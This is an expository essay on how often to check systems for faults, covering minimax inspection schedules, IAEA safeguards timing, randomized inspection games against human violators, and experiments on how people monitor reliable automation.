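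Some faults leave no window for a check. If the vessel would burst eight minutes after a fault appeared and the response takes ten minutes, H − R is negative and no check could come in time. As w approaches zero, the threshold c/(Kw) rises without limit, so when there is no window, no failure rate would justify checking. More checking would only take the operator's time away from faults she could still correct. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such faults, or else for the plant not to be built. The designers might also slow the fault down, for example by keeping less material in the vessel, or give the operator a faster way to respond.

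### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a version of the time-to-harm rule and runs into the same difficulties. It checks that countries do not secretly divert material from civil nuclear programmes to weapons. The fault is a diversion, and H depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA estimates the "conversion time", which is how long it would take to turn different materials into the metal components of a weapon. It assumes that the country already has all the necessary facilities, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts.

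The Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995, base the frequency of inspections on the premise that any country might be able to do this, whatever is known about that country. This is almost purely a worst-case rule. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals from the glossary's previous edition. Those goals applied unless the IAEA had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

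| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion (previous edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | one year |

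Cochran pointed out that the goals for metal are puzzling because a month is much longer than the conversion time, for which he considered 7–10 days realistic. He estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. If inspectors visit once a month and the diversion happens at a random time, they have a 23–33% chance of arriving before the components are finished. A government that diverted the material just after a visit would reduce that chance to zero.

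Even that calculation allows no time for a response. After detecting a diversion, the IAEA's staff must report it to the agency's Board of Governors, and the Board must report it to the UN Security Council, before diplomatic pressure can begin. Cochran argued that ten days, or even a month, is too short for this. For metal, then, R is longer than H, so there is no window. More frequent inspections would not create one, although they might deter a government that feared early exposure, and deterrence is one of the official purposes of safeguards. A larger window would require keeping less of this material in civil use.

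The choice of credible faults matters just as much here. The three-month goal for irradiated fuel assumes that a country needs time to extract the plutonium. Cochran objected that a country legally extracting plutonium at a declared reprocessing plant could divert material that was already separated, so its conversion time should be weeks instead of months. Measurement errors at such a plant amount to 0.5–1% of the material passing through it. He estimated that at a large plant, these errors could hide the diversion of enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month. Inspecting the accounts more often would not reveal the diversion unless the measurements also improved.

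The advisers who proposed the goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines rather than requirements. According to Cochran, inspections took place less often than the goals specified because resources were limited and member countries resisted.

The IAEA has since moved away from a uniform worst case. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace the change from rules for each type of facility to "integrated safeguards" around 2000, and then to an approach for each country as a whole from 2004. The IAEA now analyses how a particular country could plausibly acquire material for a weapon, without judging whether the country intends to cheat. It then sets the frequency and thoroughness of inspections to meet targets, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given time.

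Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can inspect some facilities less intensively if it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This can be justified by the time to harm, H, even if it also looks like a reward for a clean record. A country without a secret conversion plant would have to build one first, so H is longer than the worst case assumes. Years of clean inspections at declared sites would not be enough to show that no such plant exists, because inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites.

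## Worst-case schedules and checks at random times

Inspectors cannot estimate how often a government will decide to cheat, and the plant operator can hardly estimate the failure rate of a controller that has never failed. In *On Minimax Surveillance Schedules* (1961), the American mathematician Cyrus Derman worked out how to schedule checks without knowing anything about when a failure will occur. His *minimax schedule* is the one with the lowest worst-case cost.

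### Derman's problem

As in the square-root formula, each check costs c and each hour of undetected failure costs d. But the system runs only for a fixed time P, and may fail at any moment during it or not at all. In *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, Roeloffs (1963) specifies that checking continues until the observer detects a failure or a stipulated time has passed. The observer knows c, d and P but has no probabilities for the time of failure, and wants to minimise the highest expected cost that any pattern of failures could produce.

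There are infinitely many such patterns, but the observer can ignore nearly all of them. An expected cost is an average over possible moments of failure, so it can never exceed the cost of a failure at the single worst moment. Between two checks, the worst moment is just after the first, because the failure then goes unnoticed for the whole interval. If the observer has already made k checks, a failure at that moment costs

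(k + 1)c + d × (next interval)

If one of these costs were higher than the rest, the observer could reduce it by shortening that interval and lengthening others. The best schedule therefore makes all the costs equal. A failure one interval later requires one more check, so the delay in finding it must cost c less, and each interval must be shorter than the last by c/d.

Beichelt (1981), in *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems*, proved that no other schedule has a lower worst-case cost. With the same number of checks, a schedule with a lower worst-case cost would need to make every check earlier, which would leave too long a gap between the last check and the end of the period. The proof also covers losses that do not grow at a constant rate. If the loss grows with the square of the delay, for example, the intervals shrink slowly at first and quickly near the end.

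Suppose the period is 100 hours, a check costs $100, and an undetected failure costs $100 per hour, so c/d is one hour. At the end, technicians dismantle the system and find any failure at no extra charge. The minimax schedule has 13 checks. The first comes after 13.6 hours, the second 12.6 hours later, and so on down to 1.6 hours. The final interval, between the last check and the end, is also 1.6 hours, because finding a failure in it requires no further paid check.

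| Time of failure | Checks paid for | Hours undetected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 13.57 | $1,457 |
| Just after the 1st check (13.6 hours) | 2 | 12.57 | $1,457 |
| Just after the 7th check (74.0 hours) | 8 | 6.57 | $1,457 |
| Just after the 12th check (96.9 hours) | 13 | 1.57 | $1,457 |
| Just after the 13th check (98.4 hours) | 13 | 1.57 | $1,457 |
| No failure | 13 | 0 | $1,300 |

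The best schedule with equal intervals has nine checks, ten hours apart, and a worst cost of $1,900. The exact number of checks matters much less than their spacing, since 12 or 14 checks with the best spacing would raise the worst cost by only about $5. (In Beichelt's version, the observer also pays for a check at the end of the period. The first interval is then 13.64 hours and the last 0.64.)

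### Why the intervals shrink

The intervals shrink because less and less time remains. Checking every two hours could mean paying for 49 checks with 100 hours to go, but only two with six hours to go. The system is not becoming more likely to fail, as an ageing valve would. Nor is the observer trying to recover the money already spent on checks, since an observer who reached the fourth check and planned the remaining 52 hours from scratch would arrive at the same schedule for those hours.

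For a long period, the next interval is approximately

√(2c × time left / d)

At the start, the time left is P, so the first interval is about √(2cP/d). This is the formula for a known failure rate λ, with P in place of 1/λ, the average time the observer will keep checking before a failure. In Derman's problem, the observer has no average to use, so the longest possible time takes its place.

The same substitution of 1/P for λ works for a fixed accident loss K and a detection window of w hours. Checking every w hours throughout the period costs cP/w, and any gap in coverage could cost K. Full coverage is therefore worthwhile in the worst case if K is greater than cP/w, which means that 1/P is greater than c/(Kw), the earlier threshold for λ.

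*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a minimax solution for an unknown probability of failure, using the same shortcut for frequent checks. Its author, Joseph Keller, assumed that a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, rather than for the whole interval as in Derman's worst case. Balancing the costs then gives intervals of 2√(c × time left / d), about 41% longer than Derman's. But half an interval is too optimistic if failures can come just after a check.

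*Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (Leung, 2001) extends Keller's approach to checks that miss failures, take time, or both. If checks miss some failures, the balancing argument gives intervals that are shorter by the same factor as when the failure rate is known.

### How a little knowledge changes the schedule

Most observers know something about how long such systems last. They may know one percentile of the lifetimes, for example that 10% of systems fail within their first 1,000 hours, without knowing how the failures are spread before or after that. Roeloffs found the minimax schedule for this case and compared it with Derman's.

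The simplest case is a percentile at the end of the period. If the observer in the 100-hour example knows the chance of a failure during the period but still doesn't know when it would come, the best schedule changes as follows.

| Chance of failure in 100 hours | Number of checks | Time of first check | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 13 | 13.6 hours | $1,457 |
| 50% | 7 | 15.9 hours | $1,194 |
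| 10% | 2 | 34 hours | $530 |
| 1% | 0 | none | $100 |

If the chance of failure is below 2%, even one check costs more than it saves. The timing of a failure matters much less than how likely it is to happen.

Kander and Raviv (1974), in *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known*, assumed that one percentile of the failure distribution is known and that the failure rate rises with age. A rising failure rate suits mechanical parts, but it excludes some of the worst patterns, such as a burst of early failures followed by years without any. They calculated the schedule by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, and compared the results for observers with different amounts of knowledge.

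An observer who knows the average lifetime, μ, doesn't need an end date. (Without either, every schedule has an unlimited worst cost, because the failure could always come after one more check.) Beichelt showed that the checks should then be equally spaced, at intervals of

√(μc / d)

This is 71% of the best interval for a constant failure rate of 1/μ. It is shorter because the worst failures last a whole interval instead of half of one on average. In the earlier example with a $50 check, a $10,000 hourly loss and an average life of 10,000 hours, the interval falls from 10 hours to about seven. If the failure rate turns out to be constant, checking every seven hours costs only 6% more than the best schedule, so knowing only the average life instead of the whole failure pattern adds little to the cost.

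The worst case can also lead to strange advice. In one of Beichelt's models, the observer replaces each failed system with a new one of the same kind, indefinitely, and tries to minimise the cost per hour. If nothing is known about lifetimes, the minimax answer is never to check, because every replacement might fail as soon as it starts work, and then checks and replacements would only add to the loss. If the average lifetime is known, equal intervals are best again. Roeloffs (1967), in *Minimax surveillance schedules for replaceable units*, studied the same situation when one percentile of the lifetime distribution is known.

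### Opponents who choose their moment

Unlike a valve, a person may know when the next check is due. Viscolani (1992), in *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity*, gives the example of a trader who evades tax on sales. An inspector can detect some offences, such as an Italian shop's failure to issue the required receipts, only while they are happening. A trader who knew the inspection dates would start issuing receipts just before each visit and stop afterwards, so even frequent visits would recover very little tax.

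Viscolani's remedy is to check at random moments, so that the time since the last check does not help predict the next. If violations begin at a constant rate λ, the best average checking rate is √(λd/c). This rate and the resulting total cost are both 41% higher than the best for regular checks, because the average wait for the next random check is a whole average interval instead of half of one. This kind of randomness is therefore worth the extra cost only if somebody might exploit a regular timetable.

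Random checks can be more regular than this. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (Diamond, 1982) solves a problem in which an inspector has a fixed number of checks to make in a fixed period and wants to detect a violation as soon as possible after it starts. The violator wants to delay detection as long as possible. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side sees the other's choice, and an inspection at the end of the period reveals any violation.

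With one check in a period of length 1, a predictable inspector does best by checking halfway through. If the violator knows the check comes at time x, he can start at once and continue for x, or start just after the check and continue for 1 − x. The longer of these is at least 1/2.

The inspector can do better by inspecting at a random time. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) explain in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* that neither side can settle on a fixed time, because the other would take advantage of it. So the inspector needs to choose the inspection time with probabilities that make the violator indifferent about when to start.

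Consider a violator who is about to start at time x and thinks of waiting a very short time, ε, longer. Whenever the violation is going to end, waiting shortens it by ε. But if the check happens during that short time, the violator escapes it and can continue until the end of the period, a gain of about 1 − x. If h(x) is the probability density of the check at time x, the chance of this is h(x)ε. The gain and loss balance when h(x)ε(1 − x) = ε, or

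h(x) = 1 / (1 − x)

The density rises because a violator who escapes the check gains less as the end approaches, so escape must become more likely to keep the two sides balanced. The probabilities add up to 1 at x = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, where e is about 2.718. The inspector therefore never checks in the last 37% of the period, and a violator who starts then has less than that much time left.

To find the expected delay, take a violator who starts at time 0. The violation lasts until the check, and the average time of the check is

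∫ x/(1 − x) dx from 0 to 1 − 1/e = 1/e ≈ 0.37

Every other starting time up to 0.63 gives the same result. For a one-year period, random timing reduces the worst expected delay from six months to about four and a half. The inspector cannot reduce it further, because the violator can also act at random. Krieger's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (2008) gives the violator's best strategy, which is to start immediately with probability 1/e and otherwise at a random time before 0.63. This guarantees an expected delay of at least 1/e, no matter when the inspector comes.

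Many inspectors can come only on certain dates, and Krieger solved the game for that case too. If the possible dates are the ends of the first three quarters, the inspector should choose them with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The inspector can do this by throwing a die and choosing the first date for a 1 or 2, the second for a 3, 4 or 5, and the third for a 6. The worst expected delay is then five and a half months. With 100 possible dates, the worst expected delay is within 1% of what it would be if the inspector could come at any time.

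### Random schedules with many checks

With more checks, randomness helps more. In Diamond's solutions, a single random number fixes the times of all the checks. A simple schedule of this kind, though not quite the best, is to make 12 checks a month apart and choose the date of the first at random within the first month. Whenever a violation starts, it then lasts about 15 days on average, or less near the end of the year. With 12 checks at known, equally spaced times, a violator who started just after a check could continue for 28 days.

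A random shift also improves Derman's schedule. If the observer in the 100-hour example uses Keller's longer intervals and shifts the whole schedule by a random amount, ten checks are enough, and the expected cost is at most $1,067 instead of $1,457, no matter when the failure occurs. The shift justifies Keller's assumption because no failure time is now sure to fall just after a check.

Random timing can also be better for machines, but only in the worst case. Krieger notes that Derman's pessimistic assumption about failures leads to essentially the same analysis as the game. If a machine is equally likely to fail at any moment, one check halfway through the period gives an average delay of 0.25 of the period, compared with 0.30 for the random check from Diamond's game. For the plant operator's valve, regular checks are better unless jams tend to follow the timetable, as they might if a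 maintenance crew always disturbed the valve just after the morning check.

### Secrecy, errors and deterrence

The random strategies work only if the violator doesn't know when a check has taken place. If he does know, he can toss a coin to decide whether to start at once or just after the check. If the check comes at time x, the detection delay is x or 1 − x with equal probability, so it averages 1/2 whatever the inspector does. Inspectors may find it hard to visit a site without being noticed, but remote surveillance can go undetected. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates models by whether the inspected party can observe earlier inspections and base decisions on them.

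Rothenstein and Zamir added inspection errors to the game. After a false alarm, the violator knows that the inspector has used up the only check, so he can start immediately and continue until the end of the period. Even so, false alarms increase the delay less than missed violations do. By their formula, a 10% chance of missing a violation raises the expected delay from 0.37 to 0.41 of the period, while a 10% chance of a false alarm raises it only to 0.38.

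These games assume that a violation will happen, but an inspector would usually prefer to prevent it. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation if the inspected party expects to gain less by cheating than by obeying the rules. Suppose a factory saves $10,000 for every month it secretly discharges waste. If the inspector makes one random check a year, the factory can expect to save at most about $44,000, so any larger fine would make the violation unprofitable on average. If the factory knew the check would come in the middle of the year, the fine would have to exceed $60,000.

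Announcing the strategy can make it more effective if the dates stay secret. In *Recursive inspection games*, an inspector who commits to a random schedule can get the inspected party to obey the rules while inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspected party sometimes cheats, even though the inspector uses the same random schedule.

Some violations matter only if they remain undetected for a certain time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls this the critical time, which corresponds to the detection window. Suppose a diversion of nuclear material takes one month. If inspectors visit in three known months of the year, anyone who knows the schedule can avoid them by choosing another month. If they choose the three months at random and keep them secret, they have a one-in-four chance of catching the diversion, whichever month it happens in.

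### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Derman's schedule seems excessive for a machine that has run well for years. The case in which nothing fails is never the most expensive one, so its probability does not affect the schedule. If the plant operator planned for drift over the coming year, with $5 checks and a loss of $2,000 per hour, she would make about 2,650 checks at a cost of $13,200, whether the controller had run well for years or been installed that morning.

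The end date is also a problem, because it changes how often she checks even though the controller is the same. If she plans one day at a time, her first interval is 21 minutes. If she plans a year ahead, it is 6.6 hours, and if ten years ahead, 21 hours. Planning by the year would also have her checking every 21 minutes at the start of 31 December and then starting again at 6.6 hours on New Year's Day.

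Sometimes the end date is real, as when a plant replaces a component every five years or opens it for an overhaul that would reveal any failure. If no such event is due, the observer needs another limit on the worst case, and a failure-free record can supply one. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the operator's six years without a failure imply a 14% chance of failure in the next year. If she uses this figure but still assumes the worst about when the failure would come, she should check about every 12 hours, compared with the 16 hours given by the formula for a known failure rate on the same evidence.

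*Inspection Program Development Using Minimax Method* takes a similar approach to choosing how often to inspect a fleet of aircraft for cracks, but it also uses the results of a full-scale fatigue test that the design had to pass before acceptance. The worst case has to be consistent with passing that test, which makes it much less extreme than a worst case with no limits.

Another reply is to change what the observer tries to minimise. In 1951, the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each choice with the best one possible with full knowledge. The difference in loss is called *regret*, and the minimax-regret choice is the one with the smallest maximum regret. This criterion penalises wasted checks as well as late detection.

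Derman's schedule hardly changes if the goal is to minimize the worst-case extra cost compared with someone who knew the moment of failure in advance. That person would make a single check just after the failure, at the same cost whenever it came. Subtracting that cost takes the same amount off nearly every case, so it barely changes how the cases compare.

Applied to the failure rate, it makes a large difference. If the observer checks every T hours and the failure rate is λ, the regret per hour is the cost at that interval minus the lowest possible cost, which simplifies to

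(√(c/T) − √(λdT/2))²

The largest regret occurs at either the lowest or the highest credible failure rate. To make the regrets at these two extremes equal, the operator should set the checking rate to the average of the best rates for each. Checks every 73 hours are best for her lowest estimate and every 9 hours for her highest. Averaging these two rates means checking for drift about every 17 hours, which costs at most about $1,600 a year more than the best schedule for the true failure rate. Checking every 9 hours could cost about $3,500 a year more.

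If the controller might be perfect, the lowest rate is zero, and the rule is to check half as often as the highest credible rate would require. With the rule of three as the upper limit, the interval after t failure-free hours is

T = √(8ct / (3d))

This comes to 19 hours for the operator's controller, only 15% longer than the interval from the square-root rule, which used a single estimate of 1/t for the failure rate. The two methods treat uncertainty very differently, so their agreement is a good reason to trust the result when losses grow steadily with delay.

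The observer still has to choose the upper limit and could get it wrong. If the controller's failure rate were four times the limit, checking every 19 hours would cost about $21,000 a year more than the best schedule. But a controller with that failure rate would have had about a six-in-a-million chance of running for six years without a failure.

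## How people monitor reliable automation and what improves it

People tend to neglect scheduled checks when they have other work and the system keeps running. Psychologists have measured this since the early 1990s, mostly with versions of the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson modelled. Participants do the joystick and fuel tasks and also have ten seconds to correct each gauge malfunction that the automation fails to correct.

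### Steady and changeable automation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions. *Automation reliability* here means the percentage of malfunctions that the automation corrects, not a failure rate per hour. Reliability stayed at 87.5% or at 56.25% throughout for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

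People using automation with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while people using automation with varying reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the malfunctions, however reliable the automation was, so the malfunctions were not hard to see.

These percentages give a rough idea of how often people were looking. If looks come at random moments and each one reveals any failure, catching 33% of failures within ten seconds takes one look every 25 seconds on average, and catching 82% takes one every six seconds.

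People missed about the same percentage of failures when automation was steadily unreliable as when it was steadily reliable. This suggests that people stop looking because the automation's behaviour never changes, whether or not it is good. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) list consistency, workload and reliability among the factors that affect monitoring, and a controller that has never failed is as consistent as automation can be.

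The table combines the malfunctions the automation corrected with those people caught, assuming people caught the same percentage at both levels of reliability.

| Automation reliability | Share of remaining malfunctions caught by people | Corrected or caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 87.5% | 33% | 92% |
| Steady at 56.25% | 33% | 71% |
| Switching between the two (72% on average) | 82% | 95% |

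The switching automation corrected fewer malfunctions than the steady 87.5% version, but its users more than made up the difference. Nobody would make a real controller worse half of the time to gain three percentage points, but a way of keeping people attentive that sacrifices less reliability could be very useful.

### A single failure

Even the more reliable automation left participants two malfunctions to find every ten minutes, or twelve an hour. If the plant operator's controller fails once in 52,600 hours, its failures are about 630,000 times rarer. A few experiments have come closer to the operator's situation by giving people only one failure to detect.

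In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman placed one automation failure in either the first or last ten minutes of a half-hour session. Participants had the whole flight simulation, only its gauges, or a simple vigilance task. More people caught an early failure than a late one in the whole simulation and the simple task, but those who had only the gauges did equally well in both periods. Without a failure, monitoring therefore weakened within half an hour when people had other work to do or the task was very dull.

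Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, used much more reliable automation. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand for three sessions of about 100 minutes each while monitoring displays managed by automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. At 99.7%, the automation misses about one malfunction in 330, which the person then has to catch. The more reliable the automation was, the fewer of its failures people caught and the longer they took to respond. People who trusted it more monitored it less well.

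Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) point out in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* that even participants with more experience of the automation in these studies did not adjust to its imperfection. Bailey (2004) concluded in a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, that long experience of a highly reliable system or a more complex task may severely impair monitoring.

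People did no better in a driving simulator, where the failure was dangerous and they were at the wheel. Twenty people rode in an automated car that usually followed the car in front at a gap of a second or a quarter of a second. When the automation failed, only half of them took over the speed control, which they had to do to avoid ending up ten centimetres from the car ahead.

Single-failure experiments are realistic but imprecise. A participant who has seen the automation fail is no longer naive about it, so each person supplies only one useful observation. If ten of twenty people catch a failure, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Onnasch and colleagues also cite several studies in which people adjusted their monitoring to the automation's reliability almost perfectly. Most of these studies, on both sides, counted only the failures people caught or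 missed, but even an observer who checks at the optimal rate will miss some.

### Comparing people with an optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker that recorded people's gaze 30 times a second. Their chapter *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, in *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004), compares these recordings with the optimum from their model to test whether anyone had been complacent in Moray's sense.

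The model has a cost function for each task. For the gauges, the cost is the proportion of automation failures the person misses. For the joystick task, it is the proportion of time the aircraft is off target, and for the fuel task, the proportion of time the level is outside its limits. Each cost is 1 if the person never looks and falls to 0 as the person looks more often, up to once a second. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, because one look a minute is hardly better than none and extra looks help little when the person already looks often.

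To find the shape of each curve, they measured performance at three metronome-paced rates of looking. They drew the curve through the middle result, took its slope from the other two, and then checked that it passed close enough to both of those. With x, y and z as the looks per second at the gauges, the joystick task and the fuel, the best strategy minimises

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

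The limit of 1 is the assumed maximum of one look per second. The solution divides the looks as follows.

| Automation reliability | Gauges | Joystick task | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 23.2% | 65.1% | 11.7% |
| 56.25% | 22.8% | 65.4% | 11.8% |

At either level of reliability, the gauges therefore get a look about every 4.3 seconds.

The 24 participants each completed twelve ten-minute blocks, with six people in each of four conditions: steady at 87.5% reliability, steady at 56.25%, and switching between high and low from either a high or a low start. Those with steady 87.5% automation caught the fewest failures. They also looked at the gauges less often than the other groups and less often than the optimum, so they were complacent by Moray's definition. Unlike in the 1993 study, constant low reliability did not harm monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected an unreported difference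 in procedure, so it remains unclear whether people respond to constancy or to high reliability, both of which the plant operator's controller has.

Rarer failures do not fully explain the result. People using the switching automation caught more failures during its reliable phase than the steady group did, even though both groups had two to catch per block. They had just spent ten minutes with automation that left them seven per block, which may have kept them looking.

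The other groups also fell short of ideal monitoring. In three of the four conditions, people's overall strategy was significantly worse than the optimum. They generally looked at the joystick task too rarely and at the fuel too often.

The steady 87.5% group looked at the gauges less and less over the first three blocks, then more often, and by the eighth block they looked much as the other groups did. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which other researchers expect to grow with experience of reliable automation. But Moray defines complacency only by how often people look. By that standard, the group was complacent in the early blocks and became less so, which is odd but not contradictory.

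The recovery is uncertain because it comes from only six people, and the statistical tests did not show that looking changed over time differently in this group than in the others. The participants' own ratings offer one possible explanation for the recovery. This group had the least confidence in its ability to monitor the gauges, although the difference fell just short of significance. Its members knew that the automation sometimes failed, but they rarely saw a failure and were not told when they missed one, so they may have begun to suspect that they were missing some.

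People monitoring reliable automation also get little reward for looking. Someone who looks every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in a ten-minute block. There is one failure to find for every 20 looks with the less reliable automation, and one for every 70 with the more reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson cite an argument by Jerison and Wing (1963) that finding a signal reinforces the habit of looking for it. The plant operator and her colleagues have made more than 52,000 checks without finding anything.

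The calculated optimum is better for comparing groups than for judging a person. It assumes that people look at perfectly regular intervals and never take their eyes off the screen, but participants had to look down at the keyboard. Anyone managing fuel sensibly will also look more often as the level nears a limit, and will look again soon after changing a pump. The curves came from only five people for the joystick task and three for the fuel task, and the fuel results varied widely with each person's strategy.

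### When people check too often

Sheridan and Rouse found the opposite error in people watching a changing signal, who were reluctant to wait long between samples. To measure this reluctance, they worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's sampling nearly optimal and compared it with the real signal.

The same calculation works for the plant operator. Solving the square-root formula for λ gives the failure rate at which checking every T hours would be cheapest:

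λ = 2c / (dT²)

If each check costs $5 and drift costs $2,000 an hour, hourly checks make sense only for a controller that drifts about once every 200 hours. Hers has run for six years without drifting. Either she doubts that it is as free of drift as its record suggests, or she is checking for something else, such as a jammed valve.

People also overreact to automation that fails often. In an experiment that Christopher Wickens and colleagues published in 2005, participants controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft with the help of an alarm that was only 60% reliable because it missed events. According to Onnasch and colleagues, these participants looked at the task the alarm was meant to help with more than people who had no alarm, and still did worse at it.

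People therefore seem to check too much when each check tells them something new or when they have recently seen failures. They seem to check too little when nothing ever happens and other tasks need attention, which is the situation of an operator whose system has never failed.

### Looking without seeing

People can look at a gauge without properly checking it. In the eye-tracking experiment, people who left longer gaps between looks at the gauges caught fewer failures, but the correlation was −0.57, so the gaps accounted for only about a third of the variation. The steady 87.5% group also kept catching fewer failures than the others after its looking had recovered.

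*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains complacency in terms of attention: people can look at the right instrument while attending to something else. An experiment by Duley and colleagues (1997) supports this. They laid the gauges over the joystick task in the centre of the screen, and people still missed failures of the automation even though they were already looking there to steer the aircraft.

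A record of eye movements or a log of readings may therefore show more checks than took place, as the hourly plots on the *Royal Majesty* did. One remedy is to require a result that the observer can get only by paying attention. If the plant operator had to write down the difference between her two thermometer readings, she would have to look at both and compare them.

### Long watches

Attention also declines with time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. In Mackworth's best-known vigilance experiment, people watched a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

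Attention can start to decline sooner at work. Sharpe and colleagues cite a recent review that found a decline within 5 to 15 minutes among military, medical, nuclear and air-traffic staff and lifeguards. Some lifeguards were doing worse after five minutes. Experience reduced the decline but did not prevent it, and even people with long training in meditation eventually lost attention. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil help substantially but do not prevent the decline entirely.

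The review's effects look very large, but they are measured with partial eta squared, which leaves out the variation that other factors explain. Sharpe and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they interpret the effects as showing that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention. Others think people gradually lose control over where their attention goes, a problem that better strategies might correct. Sharpe and colleagues suspect a biological limit that neither training nor motivation can remove, but they call this an open question. They acknowledge evidence that experienced operators can partly compensate in real jobs. They also say there is no agreed standard for how long anyone should monitor without a break.

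The vigilance decrement is mainly an argument against continuous watching. If the plant operator does a two-minute comparison every half hour, her attention has little time to fade during a check, and she has 28 minutes for other work in between. She is more likely to forget the check or copy down the numbers without thinking. If the detection window were only two minutes, she would have to watch all the time, and the evidence suggests she would soon start missing things.

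The decline changes the best checking interval only modestly when losses grow steadily with delay. If checks miss 26% of failures instead of 16%, the formula for imperfect checks gives a checking rate about 11% higher. But the formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a failure. An operator who has stopped paying attention may miss the same failure every time, and extra checks would then add little.

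### Rare targets

Rarity also makes things easier to miss, even in a short search. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed X-rays of known breast cancers into the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% when reading the same X-rays in a set where half of the cases were cancers.

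Some of this is reasonable. When a target is rare, a doubtful shape is more likely to be harmless. Signal detection theory, which describes decisions from unclear evidence, gives the best rule for an observer who thinks there is a probability p of a fault. The observer should report a fault if the evidence is at least β times as likely with a fault as without one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

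Suppose the plant operator checks for a jammed valve every half hour and expects one jam every 52,600 hours. Each check then has about a 1 in 105,000 chance of finding one. If she treats a false alarm and a missed jam as equally bad, β is about 105,000, and she will dismiss almost any odd reading. But a false alarm might cost $500 for a technician's visit, while a missed jam might cost $100 million for a burst vessel. With those costs β is about 0.5, so she should send the technician even if the reading is slightly more likely with a working valve than a jammed one.

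People who get used to finding nothing probably learn the first rule, because they learn from experience only that targets are rare. They need instructions or training to learn how serious a miss is. No laboratory experiment has targets as rare as one in 105,000, so the miss rate at that level could well be higher than 30%.

### Failures in training

One remedy is to let people see the automation fail before they start work. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could. Verifying each diagnosis required certain information, and the researchers measured how much of it participants looked at. This gave them a standard for the right amount of checking, as Moray had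 wanted.

People generally checked less than they should have. Those who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more than those who had only heard about it, but still not always enough. Some people followed the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be those who had checked least.

This kind of training makes people check more often, but it changes how often they need to check only if it also makes them respond faster. If practice with a simulated jam cut the time the operator needs to open the bypass from eight minutes to five, her detection window would grow from 30 minutes to 33, and she could make about 9% fewer checks.

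The experiment was short, so it gives little evidence about whether the effect would last through six years of normal operation. Onnasch and colleagues note that people adapt quickly to automation and that even one failure can change how they behave. The effect might fade just as quickly, so an annual exercise seems safer than a single course at the start of the job.

### Planted faults

At airports, software known as threat image projection occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message saying the threat was fake. Screeners therefore see apparent threats more often, and the software records how many of the inserted ones each screener catches.

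In the closest laboratory evidence, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets if they had regular short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told immediately whether they were right. People generally also raise more false alarms when they expect more targets. It is hard to know how many more real weapons screeners catch because of planted images, since real weapons are rare and nobody records the ones that get through. Screeners might also learn to recognise the planted images rather than threats in general.

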